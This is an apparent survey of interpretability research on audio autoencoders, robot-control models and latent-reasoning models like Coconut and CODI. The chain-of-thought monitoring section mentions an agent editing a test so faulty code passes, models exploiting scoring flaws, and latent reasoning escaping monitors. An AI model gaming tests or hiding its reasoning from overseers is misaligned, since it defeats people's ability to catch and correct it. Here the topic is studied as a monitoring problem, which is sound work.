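In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) label features with acoustic measurements. They train SAEs on the compressed representations used by EnCodec and by the music generator DiffRhythm, then learn a linear map from the features to levels of pitch, loudness and timbre. This lets them follow how each property develops as DiffRhythm generates a piece. Aparin and colleagues, however, left EnCodec out of their study because its features weren't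 sparse enough.

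## Robot-control models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, called the backbone, which already accepts pictures as visual tokens, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The backbone comes with a vocabulary of words, but the robot's movements must be specified as numbers. The results a lens can return depend on how the model converts words into numbers.

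### Three ways to output a movement

OpenVLA, an open model built on Llama-2-7B, describes each step of a movement with the usual seven numbers for position, rotation and the gripper. It divides each number's range into 256 bins and outputs one token per number. Llama's tokenizer has only 100 spare tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 least-used entries in its vocabulary (*OpenVLA*, 2024).

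The bins cover the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). After rescaling to run from −1 to 1, each bin is 2/256, or about 0.0078, wide. A value of 0.30 goes into bin

$$\left\lfloor \frac{0.30 + 1}{0.0078} \right\rfloor = 166$$

which covers 0.297 to 0.305. If sideways movements in the training data ran from −2 cm to 2 cm, this token would mean about 6 mm to one side, give or take a tenth of a millimetre.

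The tokenizer's original list still maps each action token to the rare piece of text it used to stand for, so a readout that uses this list would print that text. A correct readout gives a bin number, and the reader also has to know which of the seven numbers the model is producing, because bin 166 means a shift at one position and a rotation at another. Rank matters less than it does for words, because the top ten tokens could be ten neighbouring bins that together span only 0.08. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) found that a fine-tuned OpenVLA chose the exact bin slightly less often than the original model but landed within five bins of it more often.

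Consecutive steps are usually very similar, so a model can do well in training by copying its last action token, as *TokenPB* (2026) points out. *FAST* (2025) therefore compresses a whole chunk of steps at once. It applies a cosine transform to each of the movement's numbers, which separates slow trends from quick changes. It then rounds the results to integers and compresses them with byte-pair encoding, the algorithm that also builds word vocabularies.

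If one number takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over four steps, the transform gives about 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. Multiplying by 10 and rounding gives 5, −2, 0, 0, which might become one token for "5, −2" and another for "0, 0". *ContextVLA* (2025) describes how π0-FAST, a model from Physical Intelligence, uses previously unused vocabulary entries for these tokens.

When a robot-control model encodes movements as frequency coefficients, vocabulary projection returns fragments like "0, 0". This fragment means that some frequencies contribute nothing, but a reader needs the preceding tokens to tell which frequencies they are and whether they describe the arm's height or the gripper. The later codes of an audio codec are similarly hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

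Other models in the π0 family, and NVIDIA's GR00T models, have no action tokens. A second network, the action expert, produces a chunk of continuous numbers by flow matching. It starts from random noise $x_0$ and moves in small steps towards an action chunk $x_1$. In training, the expert receives a blend of the two and learns to predict the velocity that leads from one to the other:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0$$

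If the noise is 1.0 and the right movement is 0.2, the velocity is −0.8, and ten steps of −0.08 turn the noise into that movement. According to *AdaVLA* (2026), the backbone processes the images and instruction only once. The expert then attends to the results at every step.

The action expert has no unembedding matrix, and using the backbone's may not be possible. In SmolVLA, a small robot-control model, the backbone's vectors have 960 numbers and the expert's have 480, so the expert's vectors can't be multiplied by the backbone's matrix. If the sizes matched, the multiplication would return words, but training never fitted the expert's vectors to those words.

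### Why words survive in a model trained to act

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, projected the value vectors of MLP neurons onto the vocabulary, as others had done for text models. They compared π0-FAST with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it started from. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer of both models and checked whether at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens shared a pattern.

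Patterns appeared at similar rates in both models, although π0-FAST outputs only action tokens. One neuron in π0-FAST projected to "tough" and "strength", and another to Spanish first names. Action tokens were most common in the last layer but made up at least a few percent of the top tokens in every layer.

The words probably survive because training changes weights only where this improves the predicted actions, and a neuron for Spanish first names would hardly ever respond to a recording of a robot arm. Other word directions may survive because processing the instruction depends on them. The projection doesn't show whether the robot uses a neuron or training merely left it unchanged, so Häon and colleagues tested this by intervention.

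### Activating "slow" and "low"

They chose a set $S$ of neurons with related top tokens and fixed the strength of each at a number $\alpha$, whatever the input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{steered}}(h) = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha\, v_j + \sum_{j \notin S} s_j v_j$$

The simulated tests used OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a common benchmark, with ten runs per task. The researchers hand-picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons for "fast" and "slow" and tried intervention strengths from 2 to 20. The robot's hand moved an average of 27.7% further with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group, and up to 148.5% further. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so the difference slightly reversed in at least one setting. These figures only compare the two groups, so they don't show which one changed the robot's normal speed.

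For "up", an algorithm grouped neurons by the similarity of their top tokens. Activating neurons from all layers gave an average displacement of 0.098, compared with 0.086 for late layers alone and 0.007 for early layers alone. But the study measured displacement along the y axis, and the vertical axis in LIBERO's simulator is normally z, so it's unclear whether the arm rose.

Häon and colleagues ran the physical tests with π0-FAST on a UR5 robot arm. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin at three heights, and another on 120 recordings of the arm carrying a toy seal at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The researchers then activated six neurons at a time, at a strength of 10, and recorded ten runs for each condition.

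Activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the model already moved high and fast. Activating six random neurons also changed little, but the researchers tried only one such set. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than activating the neurons. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done, so the test doesn't show that a slowed-down robot can finish the task.

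The neurons may also affect the robot's movement through action tokens rather than through the words they are labeled with. One of the six "slow" neurons had four action tokens among its top ten tokens, and an "up" neuron had the action token for 0.428 in second place. Activating these neurons raises the scores of particular movements directly, whatever the words contribute. Removing the action-token part from each value vector and repeating the test would help separate the two explanations.

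### Words in a model with an action expert

Häon and colleagues' method needs an output matrix, so it can label the neurons of the backbone but not those of an action expert. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* applies the method to π0.5's backbone and reports that the share of neurons associated with motion verbs rose from 25.8% in the first layer to 40.3% in the last. The paper interprets this as a progression from what the model sees to what it should do.

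I think these percentages are weak evidence. The study's five categories (motion verbs, objects, gripper, direction and spatial relations) together cover 97% of the neurons in the last layer, so the method seems to assign almost every neuron to its nearest robot-related category. The last layer may also have no effect on the robot's actions. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) explains that the expert in π0 uses keys and values that each backbone layer computes from its input. Nothing uses the output of the final layer. If π0.5 works the same way, the neurons with the most motion verbs can't affect how the arm moves.

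Li also turned π0's activations back into instructions. He averaged the activations at each position in the instruction over 20 demonstrations of a task, found the vocabulary entry closest to each average, and gave the model the resulting string. For an instruction to move a black bowl from a cookie box to a plate, the string from the third layer contained "black" and "cookie" among repeated entries such as "QSize". With such strings, π0 completed 68% of attempts at ten tasks, compared with 97% for the original instructions and 23% for blank ones. Early activations probably still resemble the input words, and a couple of those words are enough to tell ten familiar tasks apart. On another set of tasks, π0 succeeded only 19% of the time with strings from the second layer.

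A readable word can be more misleading than "QSize". Li tested four fine-tuned models on tasks where the target had always been in the centre or one corner of the scene. He told them to pick up "the cream cheese" when the target was in the centre and "the alphabet soup" when it was in the corner, whatever the target was. They succeeded in 86–99% of attempts. When he moved the targets and named them correctly, every attempt failed because the arm went to the old location and picked up whatever was there.

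In these models, "cream cheese" refers to a place. A lens that returned "cream cheese" would decode the vector correctly, but a person would still misread the result as referring to the food. This misunderstanding is revealed by moving the object, not by using a better projection.

### Recognising an instruction without following it

Researchers can use probes to look for instructions in any part of a model, including the expert. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, probes on late layers of five VLAs identified the kind of prompt a model had received (such as correct, empty or negated) with over 99% accuracy. But π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 attempts when prompted not to do it.

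Instructions still mattered when the scene left the goal open. These are π0.5's success rates on two sets of LIBERO tasks:

| Tasks | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Different objects, goal usually clear from the scene | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| Several possible goals in the same scene | 92.6% | 5.8% |

The 99% figure is for recognising an empty prompt, which is easier than recognising a goal. When classifiers had to identify the goal, their accuracy peaked at 76.4% in π0.5's backbone and 66.4% in its expert.

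In one experiment, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* recorded the expert's activations during one task and wrote them into the expert's last two layers while the robot attempted another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, π0.5's movements matched the recorded task more closely than the requested one. Random vectors of the same length did no better than chance. The rate was much lower for SmolVLA (52%) and GR00T N1.5 (57%). The paper concludes that the models learn motor programs tied to absolute positions.

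For π0.5, however, this experiment is close to replaying a recording. Overwriting the last layer at every action position fixes the velocity that the expert outputs. If the recorded run started from noise $\epsilon_{\mathrm{old}}$ and produced the action $a$, the velocity carries it a total distance of $a - \epsilon_{\mathrm{old}}$. Starting from new noise therefore gives

$$x_{\mathrm{final}} = a + (\epsilon_{\mathrm{new}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{old}})$$

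The study derives this formula itself and confirms that reusing the old noise reproduces the recorded action exactly. A replayed movement can't respond to the scene. When the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm in tests on a real UR10e arm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, as a replay would. Li's test is better evidence that models tie tasks to places, because it changed only the scene and the instruction.

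### What averaging destroys

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used to read an action expert because it doesn't rely on a word vocabulary, but researchers have to decide what counts as one input. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that each vector in a VLA belongs to an image patch, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action. π0.5's expert has 50 action positions, one for each future step, and averaging their vectors leaves a single vector to interpret.

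*Not All Features Are Created Equal* trained SAEs both ways on five models, put each SAE's reconstruction back into the model and let the robot continue:

| Model | Success without SAE | SAE on each position | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

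OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers without flow matching, and X-VLA is a smaller flow-matching model.

Averaging can be so harmful because it erases differences between positions. If an early position contains (1, 0) for "approach" and a late one contains (0, 1) for "grasp", the averaged reconstruction puts (0.5, 0.5) in both, which removes the signal for when to close the gripper. The reconstruction scores did not reveal this problem, since π0.5's averaged SAEs still explained over 95% of the variance, presumably because the score measured how well they rebuilt the average. The study found that in models that tolerate averaging, the action positions all contain nearly the same information.

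The damage also depends on how the researcher writes the SAE's result back into the model. Adding only the SAE's edit to the original activation keeps the differences between positions. At single layers, this raised the success rate with averaged SAEs from 0% to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT and from 2% to 82% in GR00T. The study reports no such result for π0.5.

SAEs were harder to use on the original OpenVLA, which has 256 bins. They explained 87–96% of the variance, but inserting one at any layer except the last reduced success to zero. According to the study, small errors push the output into the wrong bin. But moving to a neighbouring bin would change a movement by only 0.0078, so the errors must have caused larger jumps or built up over the seven tokens of each step.

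### Tracing an instruction into the action expert

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* examined where language affects the experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It took 10,000 moments from recordings of ten LIBERO tasks and altered the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a broader term, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an absent object, or deleting the text. It measured the flow-matching error, the squared distance between the expert's velocity and the one implied by the demonstration.

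Patching every layer separately takes many runs, so the study mainly used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from a slope, much as gradient times input does:

$$\mathrm{effect} \approx (a_{\mathrm{original}} - a_{\mathrm{altered}}) \cdot \nabla_{a_{\mathrm{altered}}} M$$

Here $a$ is an activation and $M$ is the error.

By this estimate, reversing a direction had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. In GR00T, the effects of language were concentrated in the first third of the expert and rose and fell in a regular pattern. This fits its design, in which only every fourth layer reads the instruction. In π0.5, the effects of language appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and again after layer 12. Naming an absent object affected GR00T about as much as using a synonym.

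The study then checked a subset of layers with real patching. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects in GR00T, but 0.09 in π0.5. At four of π0.5's layers, the estimate for reversed directions was close to zero where real patching found a large effect. The map of π0.5's layers and the finding that the model reacts more to verbs than to nouns both came from these estimates, so both are doubtful.

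Even an exact measurement of the effect wouldn't show that a model understood the instruction. If "left" is changed to "right" in the instruction and the robot correctly goes right, its error increases, because error is measured against a demonstration that went left. The study shows where language changes the movement, but someone would have to run the robot to learn whether the new movement is correct.

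### What an engineer can change

Editing the backbone gives an engineer more useful control than overwriting the end of the expert, because the expert still calculates the movement from the current scene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* tested this by replacing the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and adding one direction to layer 2 of π0.5's backbone. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 with the real instruction, 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 2 with the direction for a different task.

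Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not on OpenVLA-OFT. On SmolVLA, the edit needed a separate vector for each position in the instruction, and a single direction shared across positions failed in all 150 attempts. The experiment added a goal where there was none, so it doesn't show that the edit could override an instruction.

Li combined tasks in a similar way. He built 20 new tasks from parts of trained ones, such as picking up an object as in one task and putting it down as in another. π0 completed 9% of attempts. Gradually shifting its activations from those of one task to those of the other raised this to 83%. But switching from one task's instruction to the other's partway through reached 69%, so most of the improvement was possible without changing the model's activations directly.

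Other work in 2026 used directions learned from activations to edit models that have action experts. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Swann and colleagues used SAE features to steer which object π0.5 chose on a real robot when the prompt was empty, and Miao and colleagues raised success on requested tasks by shifting one layer's activations towards those from successful runs. Both methods need recordings of the robot. Häon and colleagues' projected neurons don't, which is an advantage because robot data is expensive. However, the neurons' labels predicted the robot's behaviour for "low" and "slow" but not for "high" and "fast".

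Probes could warn of failures. In GR00T N1.5, they predicted with 96.4% accuracy whether an attempt would succeed, although always guessing "success" would have been right about 84% of the time on its ordinary runs. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* proposes a rule of thumb for finding the cause of a failure. If the arm moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the expert, and if it never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the backbone. The rule comes largely from failures that the researchers caused by injecting activations. It may not fit ordinary failures as well, since a model that has learned "cream cheese" as the name of a place also moves the arm confidently to the wrong spot.

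## Reasoning in continuous thought vectors

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, developers read this text or have a second model scan it for signs of trouble. If a coding agent writes that it will edit a test so that its faulty program passes, a monitor can catch the plan before the agent carries it out. Written reasoning doesn't always match the computation behind an answer, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) point out in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* that it has helped researchers notice models exploiting flaws in how they were scored.

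A model that reasons in latent thoughts leaves no readable record of its reasoning, because each step is a vector that goes straight back into the model. Developers are interested in this approach because it avoids generating long reasoning text and because a vector can hold more information than a token. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call monitoring a model's reasoning one of the best current safety techniques and consider it "concerningly plausible" that future models will reason in latent thoughts. Projecting these thoughts onto the vocabulary may recover some of the reasoning as text.

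### Feeding a vector back

In ordinary generation, the model uses its final-layer vector $h_t$ to choose a token $w_t$, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. In latent reasoning, the vector itself becomes the next input:

$$\text{written: } e_{t+1} = W_E[w_t] \qquad\qquad \text{latent: } e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design as Coconut, where $g$ leaves the vector unchanged. In CODI, a later design by Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), $g$ is a small two-layer network. After a fixed number of thoughts, usually six, a marker switches the model back to writing, and the model gives its answer.

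When the final-layer vector is a latent thought, $W_U$ no longer gives an exact reading of it, because the model never uses that vector to choose a token. Hao and colleagues note that latent thoughts aren't meant to be mapped back to language, although it is still possible to multiply them by $W_U$.

The lens might give sensible results because, in models such as GPT-2, $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the same matrix. A thought that scores highly for "30" therefore also resembles the embedding of "30", and later steps may process it much as if the model had written "30". *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites evidence that a thought often behaves like its nearest token. The argument is weaker for CODI, because $g$ transforms the vector after the point where the lens reads it.

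### Training on written steps

Both designs learn from written solutions. In one problem from the data, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the goal is to find the total time she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70.

In Coconut, the model first learns to write all three steps. In the next stage of training, one or more latent thoughts replace the first step, and the model still writes the other two and the answer. Further stages replace the remaining steps until only the answer is left. Training scores only the text that remains, so a thought has to help the model produce that text, but nothing directly requires it to contain the step it replaced.

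CODI trains the same model on two tasks at once. As a "teacher", it writes the reasoning steps and the answer, and as a "student", it produces six thought vectors and then the answer. A third term in the loss pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:".

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\left|h^{\ell}_{\mathrm{teacher}} - h^{\ell}_{\mathrm{student}}\right|$$

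Here $M$ is the number of layers, and the third term adjusts only the student's activations. Shen and colleagues leave the last step (30 + 40 = 70) out of the teacher's text so that the teacher can't copy the answer from it.

Built on GPT-2 Small, CODI solved 43.7% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. A model that wrote out its reasoning steps solved 44.1%, Coconut solved 34.1%, and a model trained to answer immediately solved 19.1%. CODI was about 2.7 times as fast as the model that wrote out its steps.

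Hao and colleagues also argued that Coconut can search several paths in parallel. If a model gives one next step a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, a vector could carry both forward until one fails, whereas writing the step out would force the model to choose. Shen and colleagues reported that CODI's thoughts could be decoded. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, intermediate results appeared among a thought's top five tokens in correctly answered maths problems.

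### Intermediate results in the third and fifth thoughts

Cywinski and colleagues tested the second claim on a CODI model built from Llama-3.2-1B. They used 1,000 maths problems with a fixed structure. In one example, a team starts with 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then has every member recruit 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third thought and 16 at the fifth. The same two positions held the intermediate results across the whole set, even when the model answered incorrectly. The final answer didn't appear in the thoughts, as expected when training leaves out the last step.

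They then replaced the third or fifth thought with an average of thoughts from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate value, but fell when they had a different one. When the new fifth thought represented a different value, the model sometimes gave the answer that followed from that value, and it did so far more often than when the replacement was a random vector.

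The model drew on the prompt as well as the thoughts. To remove the numbers from the prompt, the researchers replaced the prompt's activations with averages over 50 versions of the same problem with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the intact prompt. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, so the thoughts seem to contribute mostly those values.

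### Recovering whole solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions in four models, training Coconut and CODI from both GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. On the problem about Carmen, the GPT-2 version of Coconut gave these readouts:

| Thought | Numbers among its top three tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30, −20, 20 |
| 3 | none |
| 4 | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40, 7.0, 44 |
| 6 | 30 |

The top token at the next position was 70. A reader can therefore follow the calculation from 3 and 10 to 30, from 5 and 8 to 40, and from 30 and 40 to 70.

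To do this automatically, they started from the answer and searched backwards through the top ten tokens at each position. For 70, they looked for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then for the numbers that produce each of those. They counted a solution as found if every number turned up before the result it leads to. They ignored the operators, which rarely appear in the readouts.

The search found a correct solution behind 93% of correct answers for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and 65–71% for the other three models. These figures count numbers from the question as found even if they don't appear in any thought. Without that allowance, the rate drops to 65% for the first model and 8–17% for the others, which mostly encode intermediate results and not the numbers they calculate them from. With the allowance, the test on Carmen's problem only requires 30 and 40 to appear in the thoughts. This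 is still informative, because a search for five solutions to unrelated problems found at least one of them only 2–8% of the time.

Longer solutions were harder to find. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the success rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones. Some of the failures come from the lens. A number such as 0.5 has several tokens, so the researchers had to let "5" stand for it. In one problem, the model apparently represented 30% as "30", while the written solution used 30/100.

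### Checking a solution nobody has written down

A monitor wouldn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't need one. It has three stages:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number at each thought as the result of a step, and list every simple calculation that could produce it from earlier results and numbers in the question.
2. Change one of the numbers in the question, run the model again, and check whether the thought's top number changes to the newly expected result. Do this three times for each candidate calculation.
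3. Starting from the answer, link the confirmed steps into a solution.

In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, his friend has 5 fewer, and the number 10 also appears in the question. The top number for one thought was 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing the 5 to an 8 would distinguish the two, because the first calculation would then give 14 and the second 20. In the actual tests, 22 − 5 passed all three checks and the alternative passed one.

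On 460 suitable problems, the method found a confirmed solution for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut's correct answers when each step had to pass one check, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower, so failing to find a confirmed solution could be a sign that an answer is unreliable. The rates for the Llama-based Coconut were up to 49 points lower than for the GPT-2 version.

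The checks change the question rather than directly changing the thought vector, so they show that the vector reflects a calculation but not that the answer depends on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models use the solutions they found.

### Logic puzzles that need no thoughts

The evidence for parallel search came mainly from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words. A solver has to find a chain of statements such as "Tom is a bompus", "Every bompus is a wumpus", and "Every wumpus is a zhorpus" among many irrelevant ones. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication with GPT-2, Coconut answered 98.0% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 74.2% for a model that wrote out its steps and 76.0% for one that answered directly.

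Stopping the latent reasoning early hardly changed the answers. On ProsQA and a similar dataset, PrOntoQA, the latent models needed on average at most 4% of their thoughts to settle on their final answer, while models that wrote out their steps needed 47–98% of those steps. Replacing every latent thought with an average of thoughts from other puzzles changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

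Coconut's high score on the puzzles must therefore come from something other than the latent thoughts, probably its training, which included written solutions that the direct-answer model had not seen. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a design from Cywinski and colleagues to train models that could each answer directly, with written steps, or with latent thoughts. The GPT-2 version with Coconut's training scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without latent thoughts.

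Hao and colleagues found that accuracy on ProsQA rose with the number of thoughts, but with fewer thoughts their model had to write the remaining steps in words, where it could make mistakes. They also found that the first thought put most of its probability on one candidate and some on others, which they interpreted as the model exploring several paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading candidate was the model's final answer, so the model seems to have chosen it almost immediately. Parallel search may still be possible, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found it in models trained from scratch to use latent reasoning, though not in fine-tuned ones.

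The benefit of thoughts on arithmetic is also smaller against the fairer baseline. For Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, Shen and colleagues originally reported 55.6% with CODI's thoughts and 30.9% for a separate model that answered directly. Using one model for both modes, Cywinski and colleagues found 41.6% with thoughts and 36.7% without. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found 33.7% with thoughts and 36.1% without, so thoughts slightly lowered the score in their version. The benefit was much clearer on MultiArith, another set of maths problems, where Cywinski and colleagues measured 83.3% with thoughts and 67.8% without.

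### The same patterns without the feedback

If the readable patterns come from feeding vectors back, they should disappear in a model that doesn't do this. Aswal and colleagues trained such a model through the same stages as Coconut, but gave each thought position a fixed learned token, called a pause token, instead of the previous vector. In a second control, they kept the feedback but replaced the scheduled training stage with a different one 30% of the time.

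On logic puzzles, the pause-token model showed the same apparent search as Coconut. With more thought positions, probability shifted towards steps that led to the right answer. The scrambled version of Coconut showed the opposite trend, even though it had the feedback. On arithmetic, readouts from the pause-token model matched an intermediate result more often than CODI's did. Even a GPT-2 trained only to write out its steps gave some readable intermediate results when the researchers inserted thought positions.

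The test in which Aswal and colleagues removed every thought, mentioned earlier for Coconut, also covered CODI and the two controls. These are the accuracies for models built on GPT-2:

| Model | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed | Logic puzzles | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Pause tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
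| Coconut, scrambled training | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |

Arithmetic accuracy also dropped in the Llama versions, from 33.2% to 12.1% for Coconut and from 44.6% to 23.5% for CODI. One possible explanation for the odd improvement in the last row is that scrambled training included examples with no thoughts and all the steps written out, so removing the thoughts may have switched the model to written reasoning. A model that always wrote its steps scored 41.9%.

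The large drops don't prove that thoughts are better than no thoughts. Coconut finished its training on problems where six thoughts always came before the answer, so removing them puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. The difference was much smaller in the models that had also learned to answer directly.

The pause-token result undermines the argument that readable intermediate results are evidence of a special mechanism in latent reasoning. The model may still use those results, because later positions can attend to activations at a pause token. For example, it can calculate 30 there and use it later without feeding any vector back. The pause-token result also doesn't undermine Cywinski and colleagues' patching experiment, because that experiment changed the values in CODI's thoughts and observed the effect on the answer.

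*Scratchpad Thinking* makes a more specific claim about CODI, that even-numbered thoughts store numbers and odd-numbered thoughts calculate with them. This claim has held up less well. Aswal and colleagues found similar alternation in GPT-2 models trained without CODI's method, but none in the Llama version of CODI.

### Readable, necessary and explanatory

These results are compatible because they concern different properties. A thought is readable if a method can recover a meaningful value from it. It is necessary if the model does worse without it. A readout is explanatory if the model uses the value shown to reach its answer.

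On the logic puzzles, the final answer can be read from Coconut's first thought, but the model doesn't need that thought because it can already answer from the question. In CODI's arithmetic, the intermediate values can be read from the thoughts, and the model needs the thoughts to answer. Patching gives some evidence that the readout also explains how CODI reaches its answer, at least for problems with a fixed structure.

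A thought can also be necessary without being readable or specific to the problem. *CALR* (2026) tested a model that learned latent reasoning from images of written steps. Deleting the thoughts cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with thoughts from a different problem left it at 0.42, so almost any set of the model's own thoughts worked. A removal test alone would have made these thoughts look essential to the reasoning.

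A model's thoughts can also influence its answers without being necessary. On the logic puzzles, Aswal and colleagues amplified the directions in the thoughts to which the model's loss was most sensitive. In Coconut, this changed many more answers than amplifying random directions. Yet removing the thoughts had almost no effect, so the model had another way to reach the answer. Some amplifications were as large as 100 times, far outside the range the model normally produces. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

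### Longer chains of steps

School maths problems have only a few steps, so a monitor would need to know whether the readouts remain complete over longer ones. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a tiny three-layer CODI model on a task that can have any number of steps. The model starts with one number and at each step multiplies by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50:

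$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

In a two-step problem with the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate result is 22 and the answer is 39. For problems like this, the logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six thoughts. Patching showed that the early thoughts carried the intermediate result to the answer. The answer position took the last input, 4, directly from the question, not through the thoughts.

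In three-step problems, both intermediate results were readable. In problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two were readable, even when there were 31 steps. Increasing the number of thoughts to 20 didn't make the earlier results readable.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much earlier information the model can ignore. Each step multiplies the running total by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that number is 50 and the next input is 25, every odd total gives 26. For example, 7 becomes 176 and 9 becomes 226, and both leave 26. The model can therefore ignore most of what came before. It can't do this when the divisor is a prime number such as 41, because different totals always stay different. With primes, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate results were no longer readable at all. The missing steps in the first version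 may therefore mean that the model had found a shortcut rather than doing the full calculation in an unreadable form.

Even when a model uses all its thoughts, they may not form a sequence a person could read from start to finish. Li and colleagues also zeroed out thoughts one at a time, and measured how much each change affected the answer they decoded at every later step. In written reasoning, most of the effect was on the next step. In Coconut and CODI, the effect often skipped several steps, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early thought to the last one.

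They also tested whether a thought can represent two possible answers at once, using yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different runs. Their score was the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, which is 0.1 for a 0.9/0.1 split and 0.5 for an even split. One answer dominated from the first thought when they scored the answers in the model's usual format, but both kept substantial probability until the last step when they inserted the thought into a separate prompt. Whether the model seems to be considering two answers therefore depends on how the researcher reads the thought.

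### Models with up to eight billion parameters

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion parameters. Two other studies tested models with up to 8 billion, and both found that latent thoughts had little influence on answers.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four models to reason either in writing or with Coconut's thoughts. They then exchanged the reasoning between unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

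| Model | Written steps: original | Swapped | Latent thoughts: original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Swapping the latent thoughts changed 8–23% of individual answers, so the thoughts had some effect, but in two of the models the changes were about as likely to help as to hurt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders. But their choice of tasks made this result more likely. They trained the models on PrOntoQA, one of the two datasets where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the thoughts unnecessary, and many MMLU questions require knowledge more than calculation. A large model trained on arithmetic might rely more on its thoughts.

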